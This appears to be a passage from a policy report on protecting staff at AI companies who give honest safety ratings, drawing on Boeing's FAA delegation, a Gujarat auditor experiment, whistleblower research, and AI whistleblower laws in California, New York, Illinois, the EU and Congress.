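The FAA can take back delegated work, which is a stronger sanction than a fine. In 2019, after the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificates that declare each 737 MAX safe to fly. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of problems with production quality.

The FAA began to return this work to Boeing in September 2025, the month it proposed the fines. Boeing's unit members and the FAA's inspectors issued certificates for some aircraft, alternating weekly. The FAA (2026) announced in July that over eight months the two groups had made comparable findings about production quality. From 20 July it let Boeing issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again.

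Alternating weeks between Boeing's staff and the FAA's is a good way to test whether a company's employees are too lenient. The same factories built the aircraft in both sets of weeks, so the aircraft should have been of about the same quality. If Boeing's staff had found far fewer problems than the FAA's, the most likely explanation would have been that they were looking less carefully or reporting less.

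The announcement left out the numbers needed to judge how convincing the result is. Suppose each group checked 200 aircraft, and the FAA's inspectors found a serious problem on 20 of them. If Boeing's unit members caught only half as many problems, they would report about 10. A gap that large would arise by chance more than 5% of the time even if both groups were equally strict, so a cautious statistician might call the two results comparable. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors. They may have been under less pressure in those eight months than they will be when deliveries are late and nobody is comparing the two groups.

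The test covered only the last step in building an aircraft, so it provides little evidence about whether unit members can reject a new design. Delegation went wrong at the design stage on the 737 MAX, and reviewing a new design is also the closest parallel to assessing a new AI model. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that government inspectors will continue to oversee the factories and expect to spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

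### What unit members have that AI safety staff lack

A unit member's refusal to approve an aircraft has legal force because Boeing can't lawfully deliver an airliner without a certificate. A manager who disagrees has to persuade her or the FAA. At the company that makes Larch, the chief executive can read the lead assessor's red report and still launch.

A unit member also applies rules that Boeing didn't write and can't change. The company itself set the limit that Larch exceeds, and it could raise that limit before the next model, much as Anthropic loosened its own commitments in February 2026. No American regulator has delegated the approval of AI models to the companies that build them, so none can take that work back as the FAA did.

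A regulator helps a unit member only if it supports her. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. FAA staff later told the expert panel that some agency managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members without consulting them. A unit member who expects the FAA to side with Boeing has less reason to risk her own manager's anger.

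The FAA can also ask too much of unit members. The House committee complained that they had kept safety information from the agency, but the panel heard that FAA staff were asking them about matters beyond their delegated work, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers, and recommended that the agency stop. An employee who seems to be a regulator's informant may lose the trust of the engineers whose work she has to judge. An AI assessor who works closely with an outside evaluator runs a similar risk, and she has no legal status to explain the relationship.

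Two other problems at Boeing could happen at any company that employs its own assessors. A company supervisor had a say in the pay of people who were supposed to be independent of him, and a new reporting line appeared on the organisation chart before it took effect in practice. Unit members had these problems even though federal law required their independence, so an AI company that promises independence only in its own policy should expect them too.

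Anonymous reporting would probably work worse at an AI company. Boeing has more than 1,000 unit members, so a complaint about one aircraft programme might come from any of dozens of people. Only three people tested Larch for cyber risk, so a complaint that mentioned the three successful attacks on its safeguards would not stay anonymous for long.

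## Which protections make an honest red report safer?

A company can make honest red reports more likely by protecting the people who write them, or by giving their reports more power over the decision. In the Larch calculation, the lead assessor weighs her fear of being found out (*pL* = 5) and her hope of changing the decision (*dV* = 0.2 × 10 = 2) against what she would personally lose by blocking the launch (*C* = 8). The first two add up to 7, which is less than 8, so she writes amber.

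If the company cuts *C* to 3, she reports red, because 7 is more than 3. If it leaves *C* at 8 but raises *d* to 0.6, the left side rises to 5 + 6 = 11, which is more than 8, so she also reports red.

These remedies have different effects on everyone else. With *C* at 3 and *d* still at 0.2, she reports red, but four out of five of her red reports don't change the decision. With *d* at 0.6, most of them do, which gives the launch manager more reason to resent her. If his resentment raises *C* to 12, she goes back to reporting amber.

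Whistleblowers seem to worry about both retaliation and futility. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined what made 30 well-known whistleblowers hesitate. Among the cases with enough information to judge, fear of retaliation was a factor in 13 of 18, and doubt that anyone would act was a factor in 12 of 17. All 30 eventually spoke up, so the study can't show which worry silences more people.

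The table ranks seven protections by the strength of the evidence for them, not by how much good they might do. The evidence for those near the bottom comes from case histories, so nobody can say with confidence how well they work.

| Rank | Protection | Main effect on the calculation | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside evaluators whom the company neither chooses nor pays directly, with re-checks | Raises *p* and *d* | A randomised experiment with pollution auditors |
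| 2 | Anonymous reporting that also hides whether anyone reported | Lowers *C* | A randomised survey experiment at a garment maker |
| 3 | Rewards for disclosing violations | Offset *C* | Behavioural experiments and case studies |
| 4 | Reviews of past ratings for accuracy | Raise *p* | A before-and-after comparison among pollution auditors |
| 5 | Pay, promotion and dismissal decided outside launch management | Lowers *C* | Part of the pollution experiment, and bank and Boeing cases |
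| 6 | A gate that stays shut unless safety staff sign | Raises *d* | Boeing's certification of aircraft |
| 7 | The original report and any dissent sent unedited to a board committee | Raises *d* | Commonwealth Bank's reforms |

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could cause heavy pollution have had to hire an auditor every year since 1996. The auditor measures the plant's emissions in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and typically paid them about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

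Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 of them for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
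- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The colleges also re-checked some of the plants under the old rules and found that auditors had often underreported pollution. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19% in that range.

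About 44% of the colleges' readings across all pollutants were over the limit. The auditors reported a violation rate 29 percentage points lower, in effect hiding about two-thirds of the violations.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

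Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new rules. Because this compares each firm with itself, more honest firms joining the scheme can't explain the result. The auditors changed their reports when the rules changed, which matters for an AI company that relies on hiring assessors of good character.

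About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The difference in pollution depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

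The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest audit, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest reports would probably have changed much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They thought the parts depended on one another. If auditors had received higher pay without re-checks, plants could still have bribed them. If the colleges had re-checked readings while plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still have won business by being known for leniency.

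### Applying the results to AI evaluators

When an AI company chooses and pays its own outside evaluator and decides whether to rehire it, the evaluator has much the same incentives as auditors had under Gujarat's old system. AI companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators at random and have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the tests. Even if only four evaluators were qualified to test Larch, random assignment would stop the company from always picking the most lenient one.

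A re-check that disagreed with the original result would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than in Gujarat. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but two evaluators attacking Larch's safeguards may get different results because one is more skilled. There would also be far fewer results to compare, since Gujarat's auditors filed more than 13,000 readings in two years and an AI company may launch only a handful of major models.

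An evaluator with its own route to the directors sends its findings to a board committee and management at the same time, so managers can't soften them first. The company's own assessor then also expects a greater risk of exposure if she plays down a danger. Suppose the evaluator would have a 20% chance of exposing her, and the harm to her of being exposed before launch would be 20. That adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the left side of the calculation, which rises from 7 to 11, so she reports red even though doing so would hurt her as much as before.

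The company can weaken this protection by granting access late, limiting what the evaluator may test, or claiming that the findings are confidential. Its employees may also withhold information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in reviews where an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety policy. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will achieve anything, want to protect their pay, or worry that talking to the reviewer would break a confidentiality agreement. The paper cites an experiment in which people were willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and suggests that a launch or a rising share price could act as such a reward at an AI company.

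Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers. They also recommend that management tell employees exactly what they may share with a reviewer. This takes almost no effort and would remove the ambiguity about permitted disclosures that was central to the OpenAI dismissals. The recommendations draw on research into auditing in other industries, and the paper does not test them at an AI company.

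A compliance review can also pass a dangerous model. If Larch's maker raised its limit for cyber risk in January, Larch could pass a review in February with the same dangerous abilities. Even the most thorough review that Homewood and colleagues describe takes place only once a year, so a review in December can't stop a launch in March. Their least demanding version doesn't delay anything when the reviewer finds a breach, so it leaves *d* unchanged.

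Outside reviewers also have reasons to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, and that small firms that depend on a few of these clients are more tempted to be lenient. Reviewers also want to protect their reputations, which gives them a reason to be strict. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm, which knows how to check compliance, with an AI evaluation firm, which understands the models. But the conflict of interest remains if the company still chooses and pays both.

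### Why anonymity may not be enough

A company's response to an anonymous report can expose its author, even in a team too large for anyone to guess who wrote it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this as a game between someone who wants to catch misconduct, a person who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who knows whether he is. The suspect can threaten to punish the monitor if anyone intervenes. If interventions follow reports too closely, he can tell from them whether she reported and aim his threats accordingly, so she stays silent. The remedy is to make interventions a less reliable sign that someone reported.

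Suppose the manager on Larch deletes the three successful attacks from the results and lets the testers know they will suffer if anyone investigates. If the company investigates only after a confidential report, he can tell from an investigation that one of them reported. He can be less sure if the company also investigates a random 20% of the launches that have no report. If testers report on 10% of launches, the company then investigates 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 28% of launches, and only 10 ÷ 28, or 36%, of those investigations follow a report.

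Random investigations also weaken the manager's threat. If the manager punishes the testers after every investigation, testers who say nothing are sometimes punished too, so silence protects them less. The table applies this to the numbers from the Larch calculation. It assumes that the whole cost of 8 comes from the manager's threat, that the tester can change the decision only through an investigation, and that *pL* stays at 5.

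| What the company investigates | Extra chance of an investigation if she reports | Left side | Her expected cost | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported launch and no others | 100 points | 5 + 2 = 7 | 8 | Stay silent |
| Every reported launch and 20% of the others | 80 points | 5 + 1.6 = 6.6 | 6.4 | Report |
| 70% of reported launches and 20% of the others | 50 points | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 | Report |

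If the company investigates only 70% of reported launches, reporting is clearly worthwhile for a staff member, but the company leaves three in ten warnings uninvestigated. It could make reporting just as worthwhile by investigating every reported launch and half of the unreported ones. That costs more, but it is the better choice if one missed warning could lead to a catastrophe.

This protection suits a confidential complaint better than a rating, because everyone at the launch gate knows who rated Larch. A company could still use it for ratings by privately asking each tester whether she agrees with the final colour. The company would order extra tests whenever someone disagreed, and for a random share of other launches, so that extra tests would not reveal that someone had disagreed.

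In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a related method at a large garment maker in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers about their supervisors, according to a summary on VoxDev. They asked some workers directly whether they had been harassed. For others, they automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that a worker had made one.

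| Type of behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Reported with random complaints added |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | About 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | About 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | About 14.4% |

The employer can still work out how common a problem is when some answers are changed at random. Suppose an AI company asks its staff whether anyone has pressed them to change a rating, and randomly records 20% of the "no" answers as "yes". If the records show 36% "yes", the true share is 20%, because 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 36%. This would work for a survey of several hundred people, but with only the three testers on Larch, the random changes would make the result unreliable.

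Boudreau and colleagues found that leaving out information that identified a worker's team did not significantly increase reporting, and doing so prevented them from calculating results for each team. A promise not to record names may therefore do less than giving employees a way to deny having complained. The study covered harassment at one company, and the much higher reporting rates do not prove that every added report was true. Still, it is the best evidence that fear of exposure keeps problems hidden and that changing the reporting method can uncover them.

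Of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study, four sought anonymity and at first remained anonymous, but two of them were later exposed.

Severe penalties for managers who retaliate can backfire, as *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows in a theoretical model. A manager who would lose a great deal if convicted has reason not to mistreat several people, since several of them might report him. Someone he does mistreat may therefore expect to be the only accuser, doubt that anyone will believe her, and say nothing. Reports then depend more on what employees expect their colleagues to do than on what the manager did. In the model, a milder penalty can make reports more informative. An AI company might therefore do better to correct a softened report quickly and penalise the manager moderately than to threaten dismissal and almost never follow through.

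### Paying people who disclose violations

A reward offsets *C* by compensating the reporter for what she loses. Beri and Baker propose giving people who report breaches of AI law a share of the resulting penalty. American financial regulators already pay 10% to 30%. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, unless penalties are very large, because AI employees may be giving up unusually lucrative careers.

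Their evidence comes from a random sample of 30 cases between 1978 and 2020, drawn from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered career damage. The figures are ranges because the sources left some cases unclear. They are as hard to generalise as the 82% from the study of corporate fraud, because the lists contain famous people whose warnings became public.

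Money seems to have motivated only eight of the 30, while at least 26 had a moral motive. Only four used a formal procedure that could have paid them, so this doesn't show that rewards fail. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. The review found mixed evidence on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

A reward would have to be very large to cover what an AI employee might lose. Suppose the lead assessor on Larch thinks that disclosing the deleted results gives her a 50% chance of losing $2 million of unvested equity. She needs an expected reward of $1 million to break even. If one disclosure in five leads to a penalty against the company, the reward in that case must be $5 million. The company would have to pay a penalty of about $17 million if her reward were 30% of it, or $50 million if her reward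 were 10%.

Rewards also attract false tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many lead to penalties. A company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it, so the regulator needs enough staff to reject bad tips.

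Rewards work much better for disclosures of lawbreaking than for status ratings. If Larch is above the company's own limit but nobody has broken a law, there is no penalty from which to pay the reporter a share. If the company instead paid a bonus for each red report, it would encourage false ones.

### Judging ratings by their accuracy

A company that punishes an assessor whenever a red report proves wrong will receive fewer red reports, including fewer correct ones. It should check whether the evidence she had justified her confidence. If she is 80% confident in each of ten red ratings, about two should turn out to be wrong, and those mistakes are no reason to criticise her.

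A scoring rule can minimize her expected penalty when she reports what she believes. Suppose she states the probability that Larch is above the limit, and her penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if Larch is above the limit and 0 if it isn't. If she believes the chance is 60% and writes 60%, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she writes 30% to please the launch manager, it rises to 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33. If she reports red at 60% confidence and is wrong, her penalty is 0.36, compared with 0.81 at 90% confidence.

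Someone has to check whether a red rating was right even when the company stops the launch. The company could ask an outside evaluator to re-test a random share of models, whatever their rating. If managers chose which ratings to review, they could pick the red ones and make the staff who gave them look like alarmists.

The second year of the Gujarat experiment offers some evidence that rewarding accuracy works. When accuracy began to affect pay, auditors under the new rules reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution, relative to the existing trend. Duflo and colleagues did not randomise the pay change, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed.

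Reviewers can learn little about an assessor's judgement from a few ratings. An assessor who is right 80% of the time in the long run has about a 12% chance of being right on six or fewer of ten models. Reviewers would learn more by checking the individual claims behind her ratings, such as a claim that Larch's safeguards fail in fewer than 0.5% of attempts, because one model can provide dozens of these. They should also look for a consistent lean towards amber in the weeks before a launch, which would suggest pressure rather than poor skill.

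### Who decides an assessor's pay and dismissal

In the Larch calculation, the assessor's *C* is 8, of which 2 comes from the risk of dismissal and 6 from lost goodwill. Suppose that a committee without any launch managers decides on dismissals and would never dismiss her for an honest report. *C* then falls to 6. Suppose also that half of the lost goodwill mattered only because launch managers influenced her raises and assignments. If the committee decides those too, *C* falls to 3. The remaining 3 comes from her colleagues' annoyance, which a committee can't eliminate.

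Launch managers could still comment in writing on the quality of her work, and she should be able to read and answer their comments. Before agreeing to dismiss her, the committee could ask how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. Outsiders don't have that comparison in the dispute over OpenAI's three researchers.

Supervisors can keep their influence over people who no longer formally report to them, as Boeing's reorganisation showed. Managers can also leave an assessor out of meetings, which no pay committee would see. Comparing raises and assignments each year between assessors who reported red and those who didn't would catch some of this, but with ten assessors it could reveal only large differences.

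An assessor who holds a lot of equity still has a financial interest in a launch, even if her pay is decided separately. The company could pay her more in cash and less in shares. In Gujarat, a central fund similarly paid auditors a fee that didn't depend on how the plant did. That fund is the best evidence for this protection, but it was one part of a package, and the auditors were outsiders rather than employees. Bank rules in the EU and UK already apply the same principle to control staff.

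### A gate that needs a signature

If Larch can't ship without the lead assessor's signature, her red report almost always changes the decision. Raising *d* to 0.9 would increase the left side to 5 + 9 = 14. But everyone would know she had refused to sign. If that doubled *C* to 16, it would exceed the left side and she would sign anyway. A signature requirement therefore works best when the company also protects her job or asks more than one person to sign.

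Boeing's unit members have this power by law, but another employee still pressed one of them to sign. An AI company not covered by such a law could replace the signer a week before the launch, or describe a powerful new feature as an update that needs no signature. The company could make both harder by naming the signers when a project starts and listing in advance which changes need a signature.

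Sending the original report to a board committee is less drastic, because the decision stays with the company's leaders. The assessor signs her report, and the committee and her manager receive it at the same time, with any colleague's dissent attached. Managers may add comments but can't delete anything.

In the earlier example with four managers, about 41% of red reports reached the board intact. If the directors act on half of those, *d* is 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.2, as in the base case. With a direct route, every report arrives intact, so *d* rises to 0.5. That raises the left side to 10, which is enough for her to report red.

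Sending red reports to directors helps only if the directors act on them. Ed Pierson's letter to Boeing's directors did not slow production. Commonwealth Bank began sending its audit committee the full Red reports, but it made so many other changes at the same time that nobody can isolate the effect. To make reports harder to ignore, a rule could require the committee to record its decision and reasons within a week and send that record to the assessor. Managers can also pressure the assessor before she signs the report.

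An internal reporting channel that works also benefits the company. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to an outsider.

### What the protections cost

Requiring more signatures catches more dangerous models but also delays more safe ones. Suppose each assessor correctly refuses to sign for 80% of dangerous models, wrongly refuses for 5% of safe ones, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

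| Who can keep the gate shut | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models held up |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of three assessors | 99% | 14% |
| At least two of three assessors | 90% | 0.7% |

Requiring refusals from two of three assessors does better on both counts than relying on one, and it spreads the blame. The benefit would be smaller with real assessors, because they look at the same test results and tend to make the same mistakes. If all three relied on the twenty practice networks that Larch's tester used, two networks running old software could mislead them all.

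Independence can also leave safety staff out of touch with the technical work, as Boeing found when stricter rules made some engineers wary of talking to unit members. A company can reduce this problem by letting assessors work beside the engineers while someone else decides the assessors' pay. But working closely with engineers also creates loyalties, and a friend's deadline may influence an assessor as much as a manager's threat would.

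Giving more people access to sensitive reports increases the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at publicly listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Nobody can turn that count into a risk per review without knowing how many outsiders had access. Homewood and colleagues suggest recording which files a reviewer opens, limiting each reviewer to part of the material, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a guarded room. The directors don't need instructions for getting around Larch's safeguards. They can read the assessor's full judgement while the working attacks stay in a locked annex, as long as she decides what goes into it.

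Finally, an assessor who faces no consequences for a delay may block too many releases. Suppose delaying Larch by a month does 20 units of harm to the company and its customers, and releasing a dangerous Larch would do 1,000 units of harm to everyone. If the delay would prevent that harm, it is worthwhile when the chance that Larch is dangerous is above 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. An assessor blamed only for accidents would rather wait even if the chance were 0.1%, when the expected harm from release is just 1 unit.

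Penalizing her for delays would bring back the pressure to report amber. It would be better to require anyone who reports red to name the test result or safeguard that would lift the red status, and to set a deadline for producing it. If the deadline is missed, the decision should go to the board committee. The directors could then release Larch over her objection, but only in writing and under their own names.

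## Which protections do AI companies and laws provide today?

Most whistleblower laws protect people who disclose a danger or a violation of the law. An assessor who rates a model red is doing her ordinary job, so it is often unclear whether these laws cover her.

Suppose the lead assessor on Larch sends her red report to the head of safety in February. Nobody threatens her, but in the autumn a colleague gets the promotion she had expected. To win a case, she would usually have to show that the law covers people in her job, that her rating counts as a disclosure, that she sent it to someone the law recognises as a recipient, and that she was denied the promotion because of the report.

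Many of today's demands for better protection go back to June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover dangers that were still legal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes fail.

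The table shows how far the main laws had come by December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's AI law | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Court orders, legal fees, and remedies under other state laws |
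| Illinois' SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | The same group | The same kinds of danger and violation | The same people, plus the state's emergency agency | No right to sue under the new law itself, but possible claims under an older one |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act (since August 2026) | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely future ones | An internal channel, a public authority or, in some cases, the public | Set by each member state |
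| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager | The job back and double back pay |

### A red report under California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest AI models. According to the definitions on FindLaw, a "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The lead assessor on Larch seems to fit this definition, but an engineer who notices a flaw in the safeguards while fixing something else might not.

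LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, explains that all employees are protected when they report a violation of SB 53, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It calls the scope of that term ambiguous. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies.

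Whether a red rating counts as a disclosure depends on the danger it describes. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the assessor thinks the worst Larch could do is attack one hospital, killing 20 people and causing $300 million in damage, her report doesn't meet that definition, even if Larch is far above the company's own limit.

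For cyberattacks, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight. Larch broke into four practice networks without help, which supports her case. But if she is mainly worried about a criminal who directs Larch at every step, the danger may not qualify.

A red report about a missing test is even less likely to be protected. An unfinished test doesn't show that Larch is dangerous. Launching without finishing it could still be illegal, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the company's framework may require the test. But the law protects an employee who reports that her company "has violated" it, and on 24 February the company hasn't launched Larch, so there may be no violation to report yet.

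She has at least sent the report to a suitable person, the head of safety, who has authority over her. The whistleblower section, as published on FindLaw, does not require her to label the report a complaint.

It is less clear whether a report she is paid to write can be a protected disclosure. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects a disclosure whether or not making it is part of the employee's job. The new section lacks that wording, and a company could argue that lawmakers left it out on purpose. The assessor could reply that the new section covers only employees who assess and manage these risks, so it would protect very little if it excluded everything they reported in the course of their work. Her argument looks stronger, but a court would have to accept it.

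### Proving why someone else got the promotion

If her report does count, the rules on evidence favour her. She only has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons.

An email in which the launch manager calls her "difficult about launches" might get her past the first step. But promotions usually have several candidates. If she was one of five equally strong ones, she had only a 20% chance of getting the job, so the company has a plausible explanation despite the email. Without the email, she may be unable to show that the report played any part. A dismissal is easier to connect to a report, because most competent employees can expect to keep their jobs from month to month.

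An employee who wins can ask the court to award her legal fees. While the case continues, an employee can also seek a temporary order, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Such an order could help someone facing dismissal, but it helps less if a colleague has already started in the job she wanted.

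### A slow route to the directors

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal process for anonymous disclosures. The company must give the person who made a disclosure monthly updates on the investigation. It must share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom the employee accuses.

This partly addresses softening, since the law refers to the disclosures themselves and not to a manager's summary. The timing is less helpful, because if the directors received a set of disclosures on 1 February, the company could wait until 1 May to send the next, two months after Larch's launch. Anonymity also offers little protection in a team of three.

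Companies may not use contracts to stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, so they could not enforce exit agreements like OpenAI's old ones against such disclosures. But the list of recipients leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. An assessor who takes her concerns to METR therefore gets no protection from this section of the law, even though OpenAI's October dismissals centred on dealings with outside safety groups.

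The effect of SB 53 will depend a lot on how well the Attorney General's office handles the reports it receives. Ganz and Koch note in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. They also cite research showing that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously.

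### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill protected whistleblowers, but lawmakers removed that protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk lists its absence as a notable difference from California's law. A National Law Review article says the RAISE Act bans retaliation, but it is probably describing an earlier version of the bill.

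Assessors in New York can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. It protects an employee who tells a supervisor about an activity that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It applies whether or not reporting the danger is part of her job, and it doesn't require 50 victims or $1 billion of damage. For a routine red report, this law could be more useful than SB 53.

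Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version that passed the bill's first chamber, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies California's definition of a covered employee and most of California's whistleblower section, including the anonymous process and the quarterly reports to directors.

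That text provides weaker enforcement. It gives employees no right to sue under the Act, and it doesn't list retaliation among the violations for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Employees would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the bill extends to cover reports of violations of the new law. The Whistleblower Act already protects employees who tell a supervisor or board member about an activity they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger. So in Illinois, as in New York, the general whistleblower law fits a routine red report better than the AI law does.

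SB 315 would require more outside checks than California's law does. From 2028, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor could have no financial interest in the company, and its pay could not depend on what it found. It would see unredacted documents and have to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

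An auditor that asked for the drafts could discover that managers had rewritten red reports. But the company would still choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The penalties are also small. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so that fine would always be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

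### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

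The bill would cover independent contractors as well as employees. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That is a strong remedy for dismissal. For someone who missed a promotion, the lost pay is the difference between the two salaries. If the new job paid $40,000 a year more and the case took two years, twice her lost pay would be $160,000.

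The bill protects reports of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. The report of 24 February describes a danger, but the company has not yet had a chance to respond to it. If the chief executive launched Larch anyway, the assessor could write a second report saying so, which would be more likely to qualify for protection. But she would then be accusing her employer, which many assessors would be reluctant to do.

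Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think the bill of the same name meets most of the standards for a good whistleblower law. They warn that it could still fail to protect outside evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

Another federal bill could weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But according to a summary that one of its sponsors published on 19 November, the bill would let more protective state laws stand. Even if the bill left California's ban on retaliation alone, it could reduce what the ban covers, because an employee can report a violation of the state's AI law only while that law imposes duties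 on her employer.

A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that it was still unclear what Congress would do about AI.

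### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 deals with missed promotions more directly than the American laws do. The retaliation it forbids includes withholding a promotion and giving a negative performance assessment. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for a justified reason.

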